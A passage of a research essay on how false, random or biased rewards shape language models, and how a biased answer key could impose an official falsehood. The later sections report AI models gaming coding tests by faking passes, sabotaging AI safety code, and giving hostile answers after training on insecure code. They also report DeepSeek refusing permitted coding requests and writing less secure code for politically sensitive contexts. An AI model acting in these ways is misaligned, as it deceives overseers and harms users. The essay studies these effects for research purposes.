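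Researchers could test this directly by inventing a country and writing a true account of its history and a consistently false one, each in the same number of documents. They could then vary how many harvest tables, maps and letters contradict the false account, and train a model from scratch on each version of the collection. The results would show how many contradicting documents are needed before a model begins to favour the true account.

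## False rewards and their effects across domains

Pretraining also limits what a later reward can teach a model. A false answer key has no effect on a model that never gives the false answer, so trainers who want the model to give it may first have to teach it that answer another way. Training on false answers can also change how a model behaves on subjects the key doesn't cover.

### Answers that a model never gives

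In the 7 × 8 example, GRPO cannot move a model towards 54 if all eight of its answers are 56. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems on which no answer earns a reward the dead zone. If the model gives 54 with probability *p*, a group of *K* answers contains no 54 with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, as *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. If *p* is one in a million, trainers would need about 125,000 groups of eight, on average, to get the first 54.

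This limit protects the answers the model already favours, right or wrong. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that training does not penalise a wrong answer when every response in the group gives it.

A model has much less protection from false rewards on questions that it answers in several ways. It may always name the NKVD when asked who shot the officers at Katyn, but offer four different motives when asked why Stalin approved the killings. An answer key that picked any of those motives could start rewarding that motive in the first round. Contested questions often draw varied answers, so they may be the easiest place to impose an official view.

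Supervised training removes the protection, because it makes a supplied answer more likely even if the model would never have produced it. Take a one-word answer. The model gives each possible word a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Let *z* be the raw score of 54 and *p* its probability. Supervised training on 54 increases log *p*, while reinforcement learning with 54 as the key increases the expected reward, which is *p* itself. The strength of each push on *z* is

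$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.001, the supervised push is 0.999 and the reinforcement learning push is 0.000999, a thousand times weaker. GRPO narrows the gap by dividing by the standard deviation, but with groups of eight the supervised push is still nearly 400 times stronger.

Trainers already use outside help when a model fails to find correct answers on its own. *MAG* (2026), which trains models to use websites, adds stored successful runs to groups of attempts that would otherwise all fail. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) shows the model part of a reference solution to problems it failed to solve in 64 attempts. Someone with a false answer key could use either method to teach wrong answers, or could first use invented documents to implant the false belief. But *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) warns that training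 a model to copy answers it almost never gives requires larger updates, which can disturb more of what it has learned.

### Wrong rewards and better scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding wrong answers does not always make a model worse at mathematics, and that random rewards can improve it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

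| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were ones the model had given most often, so it could easily produce them again. When the researchers set the chance of a random reward to zero, the model did not change, as the formula predicts.

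By contrast, Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo 2 gained little or got worse with random or wrong rewards, though correct rewards still helped OLMo 2. The researchers traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training, even with random rewards, raised the share with code above 90%. Starting each reply with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score to 64.4% without any training.

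Shao and colleagues suggest that the clipping rule, which limits how much one update can change a word's probability, made training on random rewards reinforce the model's existing habits. With a 20% limit, a word's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this effect is too small to account for the gains from random rewards, and report similar gains in some Llama models.

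### The dispute over contamination

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's rate fell to zero on problems published after its release. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic.

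Part of the original gain may also have come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training when they left out the standard chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that a claim of improved reasoning should require at least a larger gain than a better prompt achieves without training.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the set of wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used and removed 16.4% of it because those labels were correct or might be. A model trained on the remaining wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the box. A model trained with random whole numbers as the answer key ended up worse than it started. Few of its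 answers would have matched the key, but a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, so these rare matches may have caused the decline.

Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from soon after it moved on to more selective, task-focused text. They trained both on the same stored answers to newly generated problems, with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The later version must therefore have contained some ability that the rewards brought out. Its results varied widely between runs, as expected if chance determined which habits the rewards strengthened.

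*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers and describes the cause of these gains as unsettled. In a revised summary from February 2026, Shao and colleagues themselves say that large gains from random rewards need not mean the model has become more capable. Most plausibly, almost any reward can bring out a skill the model already has but uses unreliably, and familiar test questions exaggerated the effect. In mathematics this slightly favors correct answers, because pretraining had taught Qwen sound methods that even a bad reward could bring out. The same kind of reward would bring out different habits in a model pretrained mostly on propaganda.

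### Random mistakes and a biased key

Real verifiers also make mistakes, and trainers can correct for some of them. Let *r* be the reward an answer deserves and *r̃* the reward the verifier gives. Suppose the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability *ρ*₀ and rejects correct ones with probability *ρ*₁. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r$$

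If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The correct answer still earns more, so the model learns in the right direction but from a weaker signal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, recover the true average by replacing each reward with

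$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

An accepted answer now counts as 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Correct answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. With these error rates, training with the correction nearly matched training with a perfect verifier. The trainers have to bypass GRPO's usual normalisation because it would cancel the correction.

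Even without a correction, random errors often do limited harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because the model can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added such errors to a verifier for decimal arithmetic. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model switched formats and learned almost as well as before. But when the verifier accepted any reply containing the word "python", the model learned to write code and invent its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting any reply containing "Certainly" did less damage, since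 the model could add the word and still do the arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving too early.

A politically biased key also follows a pattern, and knowing how often it is wrong does not help much. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers in a key are correct and the other 50 repeat a government's false claims about a border. A correction based on the overall 5% error rate adjusts every reward by the same rule, so the official answer still earns the higher reward on all 50 border questions. Correcting those rewards would require knowing which 50 answers are false, and anyone who knew that could fix the key. Collecting more answers from the model would average out random errors but not these, because the key would give the same false verdict each time.

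Zhu and Kang's experiments support this. A correction method designed for random errors gave no significant improvement when the wrong labels depended on the question. Correcting the labels by hand did help in another task, turning ordinary questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples, and models trained on the original labels were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. One researcher corrected each label and a second checked it, and they disagreed only twice. On a contested question, people who disagree about the answer would also disagree about how to correct the label.

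### From bad code to bad advice

Training a model on bad answers in one subject can affect its behavior in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it wished for. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The trained model also gave more false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for common misconceptions.

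The effect depended on what the bad code implied about the assistant. In a second dataset, the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was the same, but the trained model did not become hostile. A model that gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user is acting like a saboteur, and training on such examples seems to have strengthened that character in general.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. These experiments all used supervised examples, but rewards can have the same result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it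 also began to misbehave in other domains. They identified a pattern of internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona" and found that training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic source of false rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information on how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to pass. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehaviour, although the model cheated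 just as much.

Training a model on an official falsehood might affect other domains in the same way, but these experiments do not establish that. Most of them used answers that would harm the person asking, which a model could plausibly associate with malice. A false account of a massacre in 1940 may not carry that association, particularly if the model has learned the account as true. If so, the greatest risk would come from training a model to assert something it has learned is false, and an attributed answer ("the government's position is ...") should be safer.

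### Political words and DeepSeek's code

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published a possible real case. Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in context, some of which mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese government, and repeated each prompt five times. Without such context, 19% of the programs had severe security flaws. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. A website the model wrote for a Uyghur community group lacked basic access controls, while a similar site for a football fan club had less serious flaws.

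CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to sabotage such code. It suggests that training the model to follow the state's rules for political answers may have given certain words negative associations, which then affected the code it wrote. Experiments by Betley and colleagues make this explanation plausible. In one, a model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger word, and then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions only when it saw that word.

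More ordinary explanations are that the model learned from worse code in projects connected with these places and groups, or that the extra context distracted it from the task. Chance could also plausibly explain the gap for Tibet, so this most striking example is weak evidence by itself. If each figure comes from 250 programs (50 tasks, five times each), a gap that large would arise by chance for about 3% of contexts, or three or four out of 120. This rough calculation treats repeated attempts at a task as independent, and CrowdStrike's argument rests on the sensitive topics as a group.

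The refusals are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for the banned religious movement Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning a complete solution in its reasoning. Evidently the model could do the task, but something in its training stopped it. Researchers could test CrowdStrike's explanation for the insecure code by giving the same prompts to a version from before DeepSeek's political tuning. If that version wrote equally insecure code for Tibet, the tuning could not be the cause.

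### Does false doctrine damage other skills?

Any general damage to a model's technical skills seems too small to keep it from excelling at technical work. DeepSeek-R1 did very well in mathematics despite refusing political questions. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Perplexity reported that its reasoning and mathematics scores were about the same as the original's. If censorship had been holding those skills back, removing it might have improved them, although retraining may not undo every effect of the earlier training. Perplexity's tests also would not detect problems that appear only when a prompt mentions Tibet.

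Guo and colleagues' first report on DeepSeek-R1 showed a more direct loss in performance on factual questions. The model scored 63.7% on a Chinese version of SimpleQA, compared with 68.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. They attributed the drop mainly to refusals after safety training and said that the score would otherwise have exceeded 70%. The model may still have been able to answer the questions it refused. Refusing is different from asserting a falsehood, and the safety training covered more than politics.

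Faulty rewards can also damage skills outside the trained subject, though the clearest case involves mathematics, not doctrine. Gupta and Joshi report that after mathematics training with uncorrected verifier errors, a small Llama model's score on school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined mistakes that programming tests make in practice. By Gupta and Joshi's account, these lenient tests inflated the rewards during training but did not change accuracy on new problems. The damage evidently depends on the model and on what it learns from the errors.

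A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same political questions, one with true answers and the other with false ones. Researchers would then compare the copies on mathematics, secure programming and unrelated facts, with and without political words in the prompts. A third copy, trained on false answers that the original model already gave, would show whether contradicting the model's earlier answers matters more than training it on falsehoods.

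### From mathematics to facts and judgement

Some trainers hope that the benefits of correct rewards will spread too, so that a model trained on proofs and programs becomes more reliable on questions without a mechanical check. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this depends on the training method. Most of the more than 20 models the researchers examined had improved in mathematics without comparable gains elsewhere. In a controlled comparison, they trained the same model on mathematics alone, either by reinforcement learning or on worked solutions. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over fairly well to other tasks, but training on worked solutions often made the model worse at them. The sampling limit may help here, because a model that reinforces its own answers stays closer to what it already knew.

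*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) found a similar limit. Training in other subjects improved models' performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, but models improved at less familiar tasks, such as logic puzzles, only when trained on them.

The evidence on factual accuracy is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 answered 30.1% of the English SimpleQA questions correctly, up from 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, though its training included much more than mathematics and code. According to OpenAI's April 2025 system card, its reasoning model o3 answered 59% of a set of questions about people correctly, compared with 47% for the earlier o1, but gave false answers to 33%, twice o1's rate. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

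An ordinary right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard training could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. When they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the model for admitting it didn't know, the model regained much of its tendency to refuse such questions, and the improvement extended to factual questions.

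Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, also depends on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* with each answer and used the reward

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A model that guesses with a 1% chance of success now does best by stating 1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while this reward improved it without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions absent from training. Honesty about uncertainty can therefore carry over from checkable questions, provided that trainers reward it there.

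There is less evidence about moral and political judgement. *MoReBench* found that models' scores on mathematics, programming and science did not predict how well they met the philosophers' criteria. Those models differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of mathematical training. The training experiments are also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most trained it on mathematics.
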